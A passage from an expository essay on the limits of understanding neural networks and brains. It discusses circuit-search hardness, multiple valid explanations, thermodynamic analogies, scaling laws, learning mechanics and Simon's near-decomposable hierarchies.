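Training a neural network is an even closer comparison. In the late 1980s Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network of just three units can fit a set of examples is NP-complete. Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of weights, partly because they use more units than the task needs and accept any weights that work well. Interpretability researchers might also succeed by accepting circuits that are good enough. But they have no agreed score for how well a circuit explains a network, whereas engineers can immediately see from the training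 error whether a change to the weights was an improvement.

Neither theorem shows that evolution or training produces the hard cases, so we can't conclude from them that real brains and trained networks are too hard to explain. Ramaswamy finds it worrying that his hard circuits look rather simple, and he expects circuits that do more complex tasks to be at least as hard. But his circuits are hard because he built them to contain a clique problem. A brain shaped by evolution may be an easier case, more like a chip design than the pigeon formula.

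Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't match the network's behaviour. This is a reason for caution, but it could also mean that the methods are poor, since interpretability is a young field, whereas people have been improving SAT programs for decades.

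Even if the hard cases turned out to be typical, finding the right explanation would still be possible in principle, because a search through every subset of a finite network would eventually finish. But the practical barrier would be unusually hard to overcome, since better microscopes and faster chips would hardly help.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even after a successful search, we may not know which explanation is right. In the toy network, v₁ gives the correct output by itself, and so do v₂ and v₄ together. The first circuit copies x₂, while the second computes x₁ XOR x₂ and then cancels out x₁. Both match the network on every input, so we cannot use its outputs to choose between them.

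In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how common it is for several explanations to fit the same network, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained one with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the XOR of two inputs. Eighty-five different circuits inside it gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found 45,543 consistent readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

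They also worked in the other direction, by choosing an algorithm first and then looking for units that carry out its steps. They tried two ways to compute XOR:

- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

Both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways in total, even when the experimenters altered the internal states and compared the effects.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm to the network rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The numbers fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, but they stopped falling at about four gates. This gives some reason to hope that networks trained on many tasks have fewer rival explanations, but size may matter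 more. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that analysts can find several distinct circuits for one behaviour in a language model, depending on how they search. Neuroscientists have a related difficulty, since neurons with quite different properties can produce the same behaviour.

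The large counts of circuits probably exaggerate the disagreement. A working circuit with an idle connection added counts as a second circuit, even though the connection makes no difference. A network may also contain two routes to the same answer, in which case the two circuits don't conflict and a full explanation includes both.

Conflicting readings of the same unit are more troubling. Suppose a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", but an AND gate if we set the threshold at 1.5. The conflict arises because we have reduced three values to two, and it disappears if we say that the unit adds its inputs. More precise descriptions may therefore remove some conflicts, though they will be longer.

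Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not reliably narrow the candidates to one. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the units it leaves out as well as those it includes. They also consider that an explanation may not need to be unique. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, which start from different basic quantities but predict the same motions.

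Rival explanations of a network can matter more or less, depending on what they predict. If they disagree about what will happen when a certain unit fails, researchers can disable that unit and see. If they agree about the result of every such test, an engineer who only wants to predict or repair the network can use whichever is easier.

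## The comparison with gases and thermodynamics

Researchers who search for circuits look for the particular neurons or attention heads behind a behaviour. Physicists came to understand gases differently, by finding a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, that obey simple laws whatever the individual molecules are doing. Both pessimists and optimists about understanding brains and artificial networks compare them with gases. Pessimists point out that nobody could track every molecule in a room, and optimists reply that physicists can understand a gas without doing so.

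In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) consider following every parameter of a large network nearly hopeless. But they expect networks to become simpler when theorists treat them as infinitely large, as physicists do with gases.

### How molecules produce pressure and temperature

A gas presses on the walls of its container because its molecules keep hitting them. Suppose a molecule of mass m bounces back and forth between two opposite walls of a cubic box with sides of length L. If its speed in that direction is v, it hits the same wall every 2L/v seconds, and each bounce changes its momentum by 2mv. The average force on the wall is the change in momentum divided by the time between hits, or mv²/L. Dividing by the wall's area, L², gives a pressure of mv²/V, where V is the volume of the box.

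The pressures from N molecules add up. Molecules move equally in all three directions on average, so only a third of their average squared speed counts towards any one pair of walls:

PV = ⅓ × N × m × (average of speed²)

Experiments on thin gases had already given PV = NkT, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is a fixed number called Boltzmann's constant. The two equations agree if

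average of (½ × m × speed²) = (3/2) × kT

Temperature is therefore a measure of the molecules' average energy of motion. This is a mechanistic explanation of the gas law. Squeezing a gas into half the space at the same temperature doubles its pressure because the molecules have less far to travel between walls, so they hit the walls more often.

Pressure would be much less useful if it fluctuated widely from moment to moment. Suppose a box contains 100 molecules, each equally likely to be in the left or the right half. The left half will typically contain 50, give or take 5, so its density varies by about 10 per cent. With a million molecules, it will typically contain 500,000, give or take 500, so its density varies by about 0.1 per cent. For N molecules, the relative fluctuation is about 1/√N. For a mole of gas, which is about 6 × 10²³ molecules, it is roughly one part in a trillion.

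This rule holds only if the molecules are nearly independent of one another. If every pair of units has a correlation of 0.05, averaging over more units soon stops reducing the fluctuations. The average of a million such units fluctuates about as much as the average of 20 independent ones.

### Entropy as missing information

Someone who knows a gas's temperature and pressure still knows almost nothing about its individual molecules. Entropy measures how much information is missing. Suppose a friend tosses ten coins and tells us only that five of them landed heads. There are 252 ways this could have happened, and we would need about eight well-chosen yes-or-no questions to find out which one did, because 2⁸ = 256. The entropy of the coins, given what the friend told us, is therefore about 8 bits. Physicists usually write the entropy of a gas as

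S = k ln W

where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that would give the same measurements. Dividing S by k ln 2 converts it into bits.

Chemists' tables list the entropy of a mole of argon (40 grams) as about 155 joules per kelvin at 25 °C and ordinary pressure, which is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ bits, or 27 bits per atom. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The argon therefore contains a trillion times as much unknown detail as the network's entire weight file. Physicists still understand the argon far better, so missing detail alone does not prevent us from understanding a system.

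However, the position of each weight in a network matters much more than which atom has which velocity in a gas. If someone could shuffle the velocities of the argon atoms at random, the temperature would stay exactly the same and the pressure would hardly change. If someone shuffled the weights within each layer of Kimi K3, the average weight in each layer would also stay the same, but the model would write gibberish.

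### When a few quantities are enough

In physics, coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with a few summary quantities. This works for a gas partly because the summary quantities predict one another. Anyone who knows the volume, temperature and number of molecules can calculate the pressure. The molecules of a pure gas are also alike, so it doesn't matter which of them hits the wall. An argon atom in a room collides billions of times a second, which quickly erases almost every trace of its earlier motion.

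Whether a coarse-grained description is useful also depends on what we want to know. An engineer can use temperature and pressure to work out how hard a gas will push on a piston, but not where a particular atom will be in an hour.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that the analogy fails for the more complicated things brains do. Atoms in a gas are identical and interchangeable, and they soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of events as far back as the animal's birth. The two researchers accept that a simplified model might work for something less complicated, such as predicting how people move their eyes.

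These differences are real, but a system can have reliable averages even if its parts differ and retain effects of their past. In *Science and Complexity*, the mathematician Warren Weaver (1948) pointed out that a life insurance company can't know when any one customer will die, but it knows reliably how often customers die. The customers are all different and remember their pasts, but the company can ignore this because most deaths are independent of one another and it only needs to know how many there will be. Similarly, there may well be reliable laws about large groups of neurons. Lillicrap and Kording's objection is much stronger if we want to know how a brain recognises a balloon, because that depends on what its particular cells have learned.

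Weaver used a billiard table to explain when statistics works. Physicists can easily predict the motion of one ball. Two or three balls are much harder, and ten or fifteen are unmanageable in practice. But with millions of balls on a huge table, the problem becomes easier again if we only want averages, such as how many balls hit a stretch of the rail each second. This works only if the balls are moving in a disorderly way. If someone lined them up along one rail and sent them all straight across the table, they would never hit each other, and the usual statistics would give the wrong answer.

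Weaver called problems like the crowded billiard table "disorganized complexity". He thought science had barely begun to deal with "organized complexity", where many factors are "interrelated into an organic whole". His examples include why an evening primrose opens when it does, what a gene is, and what determines the price of wheat. The number of factors matters less than how they are organised. A brain or a trained network is a case of organized complexity, since its abilities depend on which parts connect to which.

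He thought such problems could be solved, and he wanted scientists to learn how within fifty years. He placed his hopes in the new electronic computers and in teams that mixed several specialities. Some of the problems on his list turned out to be easier than he expected. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA, which soon helped biologists explain what genes are and how living things copy them. They found the structure by working out how the parts of one kind of molecule fit together, which an average over many different molecules would not have shown.

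Ecologists have a similar difficulty with averages. Beckage, Gross and Kauffman (2011) argued in *The limits to prediction in ecological systems* that many ecosystems are irreducible. They say it may be possible to predict roughly which mix of tree species a forest will have, but impossible to predict which species will fill the gap left by a particular fallen tree. They suspect that most ecosystems are "small-to-middle-number systems", in which local interactions matter too much for averages to be reliable. A tree competes mainly with its neighbours, whereas gas molecules mix thoroughly. Beckage and colleagues also conjecture that ecosystems become harder to predict as they grow more complex, but only up to a threshold, which may be quite low.

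Each neuron in a brain receives signals from its own particular partners. So although a brain with 86 billion neurons is hardly a middle-number system by count alone, that number does not guarantee the thorough mixing that makes a gas simple.

### Hopfield networks

Physicists have nevertheless applied their statistical methods to networks whose connections all differ. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network that stores memories. Each of its units has a state s of +1 or −1, and the network as a whole has an energy

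E = −(sum of wᵢⱼ × sᵢ × sⱼ over all pairs of units)

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j. To store one pattern, we set each weight to the product of the two units' states in that pattern. To store several, we add up the weights for each.

Suppose four units store the pattern +1, +1, −1, −1. All six pairs contribute −1, so the energy is −6. If something flips the second unit to −1, the energy rises to 0. The second unit multiplies the state of each other unit by the weight between them and adds the results, which gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The total is positive, so the unit switches back to +1, which restores the stored pattern. Units never switch if doing so would raise the energy, so the network settles into a stored pattern as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley.

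The formula also describes the Ising model, a simplified magnet whose atoms each point up or down. *Cell biology* (2007) notes that researchers have long used the collective behaviour of this model as a prototype for thinking about computation and memory. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used the statistical physics of magnets to calculate how many random patterns a large Hopfield network can store before its recall breaks down. They found a limit of about 0.14 patterns per unit, or 140 patterns for 1,000 units.

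This result shows that statistical physics can work even when the parts of a system aren't interchangeable and the system retains information about its past. The weights in a Hopfield network differ from one another, and the network can keep its memories indefinitely. But the calculation assumes that the memories are random, and it gives only the number that the network can store. To find out what a particular network has stored, we have to examine its weights or run it.

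Hopfield's network is also simpler than a brain in important ways. The weight between two of its units is the same in both directions, whereas one neuron may have a synapse onto another without receiving one back. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) adds that a real neuron's active and inactive states lack the symmetry of +1 and −1.

### What retinal neurons have in common with magnets

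Hopfield began with simplifying assumptions about how the units behave. *The simplest maximum entropy model for collective behavior in a neural network* (2012) contrasts this with an approach that begins with recordings. Researchers measure certain averages in a group of neurons. Of all the probability distributions that match these averages, they choose the one with the highest entropy, because it assumes the least about everything they haven't measured. If they measure how active each neuron is and how strongly each pair is correlated, the result has the form

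P(pattern) = (1/Z) × exp(sum of hᵢ × σᵢ + sum of Jᵢⱼ × σᵢ × σⱼ)

Here σᵢ is 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is silent. The researchers adjust the numbers h and J until the averages match, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Cell biology* explains that this is exactly an Ising model. The same principle gives physicists their standard formula for a system in thermal equilibrium if they fix only the average energy.

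Ten neurons have 1,024 possible patterns of activity, but this formula needs only 55 numbers, one for each neuron and one for each of the 45 pairs. For 40 neurons, 820 numbers replace about a trillion probabilities.

Researchers tested the method on the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye. *From statistical mechanics to information theory* (2010) reports that the average correlation between two retinal neurons is only about 0.05. Most people had assumed that they could ignore such weak correlations and treat the neurons as independent. That assumption works well for two neurons, but its predictions for ten are extremely bad. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* reports that when researchers grouped the patterns of activity by how many neurons were active, the independent model's predictions were even anti-correlated with the data.

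Weak correlations have large effects because there are so many pairs of neurons. If every pair among 200 neurons had a correlation of 0.05, the variance in how many were active at once would be about 11 times as large as if they were independent.

The Ising model did far better. *Searching for simplicity* (2010) says that the model accounts for about 90 per cent or more of the difference in entropy between independent neurons and real ones, and that its predictions hold in groups of at least 40 neurons, although the paper also cites a study with different findings. *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* puts the figure at over 95 per cent for groups of ten cortical neurons grown in a dish. But it also infers that groups of about 200 cells will behave very differently from smaller ones, so the model's success with ten neurons does not guarantee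 that it will work for a whole retina.

The mathematics here is the same as that of a magnet, but the quantities are not physical. The "energy" of a pattern measures only how rare the pattern is. A brain also has an ordinary temperature, about 37 °C in a patient without a fever, but we can't use it to work out what the patient remembers.

The model also does not identify the mechanism. The number J for two neurons is not the strength of a synapse between them, since two unconnected neurons can be active together because they respond to the same light. The model is also much longer than a gas law. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, so the same formula for a whole human brain would need nearly 4 × 10²¹ numbers.

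### Scaling laws and the temperature of training

For large artificial networks, the closest equivalent of a gas law is a scaling law. Engineers measure a language model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text it has not seen. Within a family of similar networks, the loss falls roughly as

loss = A / Nᵅ

where N is the number of parameters and A and α are constants that engineers find by experiment. If α were 0.1, a network with ten times as many parameters would have about 21 per cent less loss. Similar laws hold for the amount of training data and the amount of computation.

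Simon and colleagues compare such laws to Boyle's law of gases, which people discovered by experiment long before anyone could derive it from the motion of molecules. Nobody can yet reliably predict α from a network's design and training data. Simon and colleagues think that anything as predictable as these laws must have a simple explanation. That may be true, but it would explain an average over an enormous amount of text. Two networks with the same loss could still have learned different facts and make different mistakes.

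Several groups have tried to derive thermodynamic laws for the training process itself. In 2025 Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, pictured the loss as a landscape in which a river runs gently downhill through a valley with steep sides. Training drifts slowly along the river while bouncing quickly between the sides. Their simplest model has two variables:

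loss = c(y) + ½ × a(y) × x²

Here y is the position along the river, x is the distance from the middle of the valley, and a is the steepness of its sides. Each training step tries to bring x closer to 0. But the step relies on a noisy estimate of the slope, so x keeps jittering. If the steps are small enough, the jitter adds an average loss of

¼ × η × σ²

where η is the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, and σ measures the noise. The steepness a has cancelled out. Steeper sides make the same jitter more costly, but they also reduce the jitter, and the two effects balance. Something similar happens in a gas, where each direction of motion has the same average energy, ½kT, however heavy the molecules are. The learning rate therefore acts like a temperature.

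If engineers suddenly reduce the learning rate, the extra loss falls exponentially towards its new level, much as a hot object cools to the temperature of its surroundings. This helps explain why engineers often keep the learning rate high for most of training, to make quick progress along the river, and lower it at the end to remove the jitter.

A summary by IAIFI, an American institute for research on AI and physics, claims that these are precise correspondences, not analogies. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* is more cautious, describing its cooling equation as "similar to" the law of heat conduction and acknowledging that the learning rate also sets the speed of training, which complicates the comparison with temperature. The derivation is exact, but only for a landscape shaped like the assumed valley, so experiments are needed to find out whether it applies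 to a real network.

*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) goes as far as the gas law itself. A scale-invariant network is one whose behaviour stays the same if we multiply all its weights by the same positive number. During training, noise tends to make such weights grow, and engineers can counteract this with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Under a simplified model of the noise, the two effects balance when

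V = RT/p

Here p is the strength of the weight decay, V is half the sum of the squared weights, T depends on the learning rate and the noise, and R depends on the number of weights. At a fixed T, doubling the weight decay halves V, just as doubling the pressure on a gas halves its volume.

The formula is the same as for a gas, but R varies between networks, whereas the gas constant is the same for every thin gas. More importantly, V describes only the overall size of the weights, which by definition doesn't affect what a scale-invariant network does. The law may help engineers control how quickly the network learns, but they can't use it to find out what the network has learned.

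Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) argue in *Neural Thermodynamics* that randomness and finite steps in training act together as an "entropic force", like the one that pulls a stretched rubber band back. In their theory, this force leads different networks to similar internal representations. If they are right, researchers who explained one trained network might be able to reuse much of their work on the next. But Simon and colleagues caution that nobody knows how widely this convergence occurs, and that whether two networks look similar depends heavily on how researchers compare them.

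### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues believe that results like these are the beginnings of a science they call learning mechanics. It would study how training changes a network and would aim to predict averages accurately, without trying to account for every weight. They give five lines of evidence that such a theory is possible:

1. Theorists can solve some simple networks exactly.
2. Networks become simpler in certain limits, such as when each layer has infinitely many units.
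3. Some large-scale measurements follow simple laws, including the scaling laws.
4. Theorists are learning to separate the effects of the settings that engineers choose, such as the learning rate and the width of each layer.
5. Different networks often behave alike. Two image generators with different designs, for example, can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, that learned to output 1 when its input is 1 is simple enough to solve. If each training step is very small, w₁² − w₂² stays constant. With starting weights of 1 and 0.5, it is 0.75. Once the network has learned its task, w₁ × w₂ must equal 1. The only positive weights that meet both conditions are about 1.20 and 0.83, so we can calculate the final weights without training the network. Similar conserved quantities exist in more realistic networks, though ordinary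 training changes them slightly.

One of the more surprising laws is that when engineers use all the training data at every step, the sharpest curvature of a typical network's loss rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near it. Near the bottom of a valley with loss ½ × s × x², where s is the curvature, each training step multiplies x by 1 − ηs. If η is 0.1 and s is 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so x overshoots 0 but gets closer to it each time. If s is 25, the multiplier is −1.5 and x gets further away. The dividing line is s = 2/η, which is 20 in this example. Theorists have a good account of why the curvature stops rising there, but they can't yet fully explain why it rises in the first place.

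Taking a limit can also remove what we wanted to explain, as happened with infinitely wide networks. In the first ones that theorists trained, the internal representations barely changed, so the networks were solvable but could not learn features, which is one of the most important abilities of real networks. Theorists then found a different way of scaling the weights that allows features to develop even at infinite width, so the result depends on how the limit is taken. With this scaling, engineers can also choose the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

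Simon and colleagues also reply to sceptics who say that researchers would have found a theory after decades of work if one existed. They answer that successful large networks are recent, that many more people now study them, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. This is a good reason not to give up, though it is not evidence that they will succeed.

Other sceptics say that the networks that theorists understand are too primitive to tell us much about language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of language models will take a long time, but they think theories of small parts of the process are already useful. They also agree with those who want a theory of data, but say that researchers need a theory of learning too. Accepting the need for a theory of data is a large concession, because most of the knowledge in a network comes from its data, and nobody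 has a satisfactory theory of what natural text and images have in common.

Simon and colleagues reply to people who care mainly about a model's high-level behaviour that researchers should study networks at several levels, as scientists study living things through physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics would be the physics and mechanistic interpretability the biology. They also think people working with AI are more likely to make the important discoveries, though some expect AI systems to understand themselves before we do. They add that anyone who has to oversee such systems will need a theory people can follow.

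*Quick Paper Review*, an online response, finds the case for some theory stronger than the case that the theory will be broad or useful. The reviewer accepts that the rules for reusing settings on larger models are a practical success, but says engineers could have found them by experiment or with toy models. The most serious objection is that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms any particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to check whether that network is safe.

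Simon and colleagues concede much of this. They say that their theory should not try to describe everything, and that it would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They leave those questions to interpretability researchers, and hope to give those researchers' findings about circuits a firmer theoretical basis. For example, many interpretability methods assume that a network represents features as directions in its activations, and a theory of training might show when this is true.

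A commenter on the review suggests that many different substances behave like gases, but whether a piece of metal will break can depend on the details of that piece. A network's average loss is more like the pressure of a gas, because it changes predictably with size and does not depend much on any one weight. Whether the network will give dangerous advice when asked an unusual question may be more like whether a steel beam will crack. Safety inspectors use general laws about steel to decide what to look for, but they still have to examine the beam.

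## Whether complex systems divide into parts that can be understood separately

A safety inspector can check a bridge one beam at a time and then work out whether the whole bridge will hold. If people could study a brain or a large neural network one part at a time, they could divide the work of explaining it. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, gave the best-known reason to expect that complex systems have parts that can be studied separately.

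### The two watchmakers

Simon tells a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Their phones ring often, and whenever a watchmaker answers, the assembly he is working on falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, so he has to start over after each call. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and then joins ten larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, but when he answers the phone he loses only the one he is working on.

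Let p be the chance that the phone rings while a watchmaker is adding a piece. To finish an assembly of n pieces, he has to add this many on average, counting the ones he loses:

(1/(1 − p)ⁿ − 1) / p

For a whole watch, this gives:

| Chance of a call per piece | Pieces Tempus adds | Pieces Hora adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 |

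With a call every hundred pieces, Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora. Simon's figure was 4,000, because he assumed that each of Hora's attempts uses only five pieces, but most succeed and use ten. The table also shows that Hora's advantage depends on frequent interruptions. When calls are very rare, Tempus is slightly faster, since he has no units to join.

Simon concluded only that complex organisms evolve much faster if there are stable forms along the way, and he did not treat the numbers as realistic biology. He used this conclusion to explain why so many natural systems are hierarchies, with cells inside tissues and tissues inside organs. Among all possible complex forms, hierarchies are the ones that have had time to evolve.

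Stable intermediate results also help people solve problems. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. Researchers looking for a mechanism would benefit in the same way if they could confirm each part of an explanation separately instead of guessing the whole circuit at once.

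### Strong and weak interactions

How easy a finished system is to understand depends on how strongly its parts affect one another. Simon's example of near-decomposability is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, while thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Here is a version with invented numbers for two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Each entry shows how many degrees per hour one cubicle warms for each degree the other is hotter.

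| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.02 |
| **B1** | 0.02 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | – |

Suppose the two cubicles in room A start at 28 and 20 degrees, and the two in room B start at 18 and 14. After two hours, those in room A are at 23.8 and 23.6 degrees, and both in room B are at 16.3. Each room has settled almost as if the other did not exist. After 100 hours, all four cubicles are within a tenth of a degree of 20.

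Simon concludes that each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and responds to them only in an aggregate way over a long one. One thermometer per room is therefore enough after the first few hours. This is coarse-graining, but unlike the molecules of a gas, the rooms can all be different. If the wall between the rooms conducted heat as well as the partitions do, the rooms would even out as fast as the cubicles, and nobody could predict one room's temperature without considering the other's.

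Simon points out that very few of the systems one could imagine divide into parts that can be understood separately, though he thinks such systems are common in nature. He also warns that complex systems without a hierarchical structure may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because working out their behaviour would take more memory and calculation than we have. He leaves open how far we understand the world because it is hierarchical, and how far it only looks hierarchical because we miss the parts that aren't. We therefore can't infer from past scientific successes how common separable systems are, since scientists would have had most success with those systems.

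Simon also noticed that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over great distances. Someone dividing a brain into groups of cells must therefore look at which cells influence each other, since neighbouring cells may interact little.

### Why the lowest level is not enough

Even when a system is hierarchical, scientists cannot start with its smallest parts and calculate their way up. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same few fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the universe from them. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes as much creativity as finding the fundamental laws did.

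One of Anderson's examples concerns symmetry. The laws governing ordinary molecules are the same for left and right. An ammonia molecule, a small pyramid of four atoms, turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so over time it favours neither orientation. Sugar molecules, which have about 40 atoms, obey the same laws but never turn into their mirror images, and Anderson notes that all those made by living things twist the same way. A biochemist has to treat the direction of the twist as a fact about sugar that nobody could deduce from the laws.

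Superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold materials, took longer to explain. According to Anderson, physicists had every fundamental law they needed about 30 years before they explained it.

A researcher with a complete list of a network's weights may be in the same position as those physicists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that even a correct low-level explanation of a network might be difficult or impossible to turn into a higher-level one, though they think this limit can be overcome. Anderson's argument doesn't support the stronger claim that we can't understand the higher levels. Physicists did explain superconductivity, and Anderson thought that although building up from the parts would be "all but impossible" in general, analysing a whole into its parts could be very fruitful.

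### Decomposition and localisation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson based the account of scientific discovery in their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity* on two methods of reverse engineering. Scientists use decomposition to break an activity down into simpler activities, and localisation to find the part of the system that performs each one.

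A machine may not divide a task in the way that seems sensible to a researcher. If a pocket calculator adds as schoolchildren do, its task can be decomposed into adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. To localise carrying, the researcher must find the part that does it and check that damaging that part spoils only the sums that need a carry. If the calculator looks up its answers instead, no part carries the 1, so the search fails and the researcher has to think of another decomposition.

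Researchers can repeat the process on each part they find, which produces what the philosopher Carl Craver describes as a nested hierarchy of mechanisms. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, claim only that in many cases in the life sciences, looking for an explanation means looking for the mechanism responsible. Philosophers of this school need not claim that all explanation works this way.

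### Whether evolution and training produce separable parts

The watchmaker argument is a reason to expect that complex systems grew out of stable parts, but it does not show that the parts remain nearly independent once assembled. One jammed wheel can stop a mechanical watch, even one that Hora built from stable parts. Simon at first claims only that some hierarchies are nearly decomposable, but later in the same paper he writes as if he had shown this for hierarchies in general.

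Evolution may also keep parts separate for other reasons. If two organs are largely independent, a mutation can change one without ruining the other, and an injury to one does less harm to the rest. Connections between neurons also take up space and use energy. In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson studied the effect of limiting connections by evolving small simulated networks that had to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of an artificial retina. Networks selected only for performance mostly did not divide into modules. When selection also favoured fewer connections, they often split into separate modules for the two sides. These networks were tiny, but the result suggests that modules can evolve as a by-product of selection for fewer connections, even if modularity itself gives no advantage.

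Training an artificial network is less like Hora's method. The usual procedure, gradient descent, changes almost every weight slightly at each step. Engineers can save the weights at any time, so an interruption doesn't undo the work as it did for Tempus. Within an ordinary layer, a connection takes the same amount of computation whether training uses it or not. Unless engineers add a penalty, the procedure does not directly discourage spreading one task over thousands of units.

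Engineers sometimes design neural networks to be divided into parts. Kimi K3, for example, uses only about 4 per cent of its parameters for any one piece of text. But engineers make these divisions to save computation, and the parts need not match any division of labour a person would recognise.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) think that decomposability is a matter of degree and that researchers can measure it only by trying to take networks apart. Based on the evidence so far, they believe networks divide well enough for the attempt to be useful. They add that engineers could design networks to be easier to analyse, which neuroscientists cannot do with brains.

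### When everything is connected

A densely connected system can still divide into parts that can be understood separately, because most of the connections may have little effect. But many weak influences can add up. For example, a group of units might have ten internal connections of strength 1 and 2,000 outside connections of strength 0.01. If the outside influences all push in the same direction, they add up to 20, which is twice the internal total. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel out and typically add up to less than 0.5. So the same wiring diagram can describe a group that nobody can understand without its surroundings or one that is nearly independent of them.

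A system may still divide into parts that can be understood separately even if a few parts are strongly connected to everything else. Simon found that consumer spending is closely linked to most other parts of an economy, and he proposed giving it a special role in the analysis. This would not work if most parts of the system were as closely linked to the others.

The physicist Walter Elsasser argued that the effects of microscopic structure in a living cell cannot be averaged out, because over time they influence the cell at every level. Simon replied that the structures controlling a cell's slow development could be studied apart from those controlling its much faster metabolism. This reply helps less with artificial networks. When a language model predicts the next word, a signal passes through each layer only once, so no fast process settles down while a slow one continues. Researchers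 instead have to look for groups of parts that depend on little information from one another.

The parts of a system that can be understood separately may not be physical pieces. If a strong spring connects two identical pendulums, each constantly pushes or pulls the other, so the motion of one cannot be predicted without the other. The system can still be divided into two independent parts by combining the pendulums' motions. Let x₁ and x₂ be the distances they have swung from their resting positions. For small swings, the sum x₁ + x₂ goes back and forth as if the spring were not there, the difference x₁ − x₂ goes back and forth at a faster rate, and neither affects the other.

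The useful parts of a network may similarly be combinations of units, especially since networks can store more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition. Kästner and Crook respond to the claim that networks cannot be decomposed by arguing that a function that does not belong to any one neuron or layer may still belong to a structure spread across many of them. But the pendulums separate so neatly because the forces on them are proportional to the distances. The rules inside a network, such as turning negative totals into zero, break this proportionality, so a neat set of combinations is not guaranteed to exist.

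### Parts for which we have no concepts

Even if a network does divide into parts, people might not be able to understand what the parts do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if it matters to a machine's behaviour but nobody could effectively translate it into human terms. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism has two forms:

- **Strong:** people can understand everything that is important for the machine's behaviour.
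- **Weak:** people can understand most of its important behaviour.

Both forms allow people plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. Both are also limited to intelligences within "some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They offer no arguments for the idea, which resembles Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers.

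Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" could refer to the share of the variation in a network's behaviour that an explanation accounts for. By that measure, the weak form could be true even if people missed the rare dangerous cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

Kästner and Crook are not very worried about alien concepts, because scientists regularly invent new ones. Researchers studying an image network borrowed the idea of a "motif", a recurring pattern of connections, from systems biology. People can also learn to use a concept that matches nothing in their experience. Physicists learned what an electron's spin is, which is not literal rotation, from its effects in experiments. Researchers could likewise find out what activates a strange feature and what it changes, even if they had no word for it.

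This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that lacking a concept for a system shows we can't understand it. It doesn't justify optimism, though, because the history of science mostly records the concepts people managed to form. Simon's warning about what escapes our observation applies here too.

### Whether compression finds the right parts

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to turn the search for understandable parts into a problem that a computer can work on. They divide the cost of an explanation into two amounts, both measured in bits:

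total cost = cost of describing the parts and their connections + cost of relating the parts to human concepts

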